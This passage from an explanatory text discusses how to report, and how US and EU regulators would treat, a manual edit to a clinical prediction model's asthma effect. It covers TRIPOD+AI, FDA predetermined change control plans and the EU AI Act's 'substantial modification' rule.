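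Dr B's original proposal stays in the record after the two reviewers agree. If a later study supports a positive value, the next reviewer will know that Dr B already argued for one.

### What to report in a publication

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for papers that develop or test clinical prediction models. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers who follow it should describe their data, explain their choice of model, and report every step they took to build it. They should also report how well the model ranks patients, its calibration, its clinical usefulness, fairness, whether the code is available, and the study's limitations.

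A manual edit is part of building a model, so a paper should describe it and give results for the model before and after the edit. Otherwise, a reader who ran the published training code would get the unedited model. Following the checklist improves disclosure but doesn't show that the edit was right.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest using causal diagrams to check whether influential features make medical sense. The diagram for asthma would have one arrow directly to death and another path to death through intensive care. Publishing it would show readers which of the two effects the team wanted to remove.

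### How regulators would treat an edit

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. US law excludes some software functions from that definition, so a hospital that builds its own model first needs to find out whether the rules apply. If the team edits the model before seeking authorisation, the FDA reviews the edited version, but later edits are more complicated.

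The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer seek approval for planned changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. The manufacturer then doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The guidance isn't legally binding, although the underlying law is.

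The previous edition, also titled *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), explicitly covers manual changes. It recommends that a plan contain a few specific changes, each with its own test. A plan that lets clinicians "correct any curve that looks wrong" would therefore probably be too broad. A manufacturer might instead propose to replace the asthma value of 0 with a value between 0 and +0.41 once a suitable study becomes available. The FDA's examples of acceptable changes include retraining on new data and adding inputs, but not this kind of edit, so the manufacturer should ask the agency first.

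Under the 2024 edition, a significant change outside the authorised plan will probably need a new submission. The asthma edit would probably count as significant, because it would move a quarter of the asthmatic test patients from home care to hospital. The manufacturer can make smaller changes without a submission but has to document them in its quality system. It also can't use a plan to change a device's intended use. If the FDA had authorised the pneumonia model only for forecasting deaths, for example, the manufacturer couldn't use a plan to make it a tool for sending patients home.

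The plan must also state in advance what counts as passing the test. If the AUC must not decrease, a correct repair of the treatment paradox could fail. Van Amsterdam and colleagues make a related criticism of the FDA's earlier guiding principles, which focus on monitoring predictive performance. For the asthma edit, better criteria would be agreement with outcomes in untreated patients and a limit on unexpected changes in decisions.

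The European Union regulates medical prediction software under its Medical Device Regulation, and the AI Act adds requirements for many of the same products. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", defined as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An unplanned edit that changes who stays in hospital could meet this definition, but an edit made before the first assessment would be part of the original product. Later amendments may affect how the Act applies to medical devices, so a manufacturer should confirm the current requirements with its notified body, the organisation that assesses devices for the European market.
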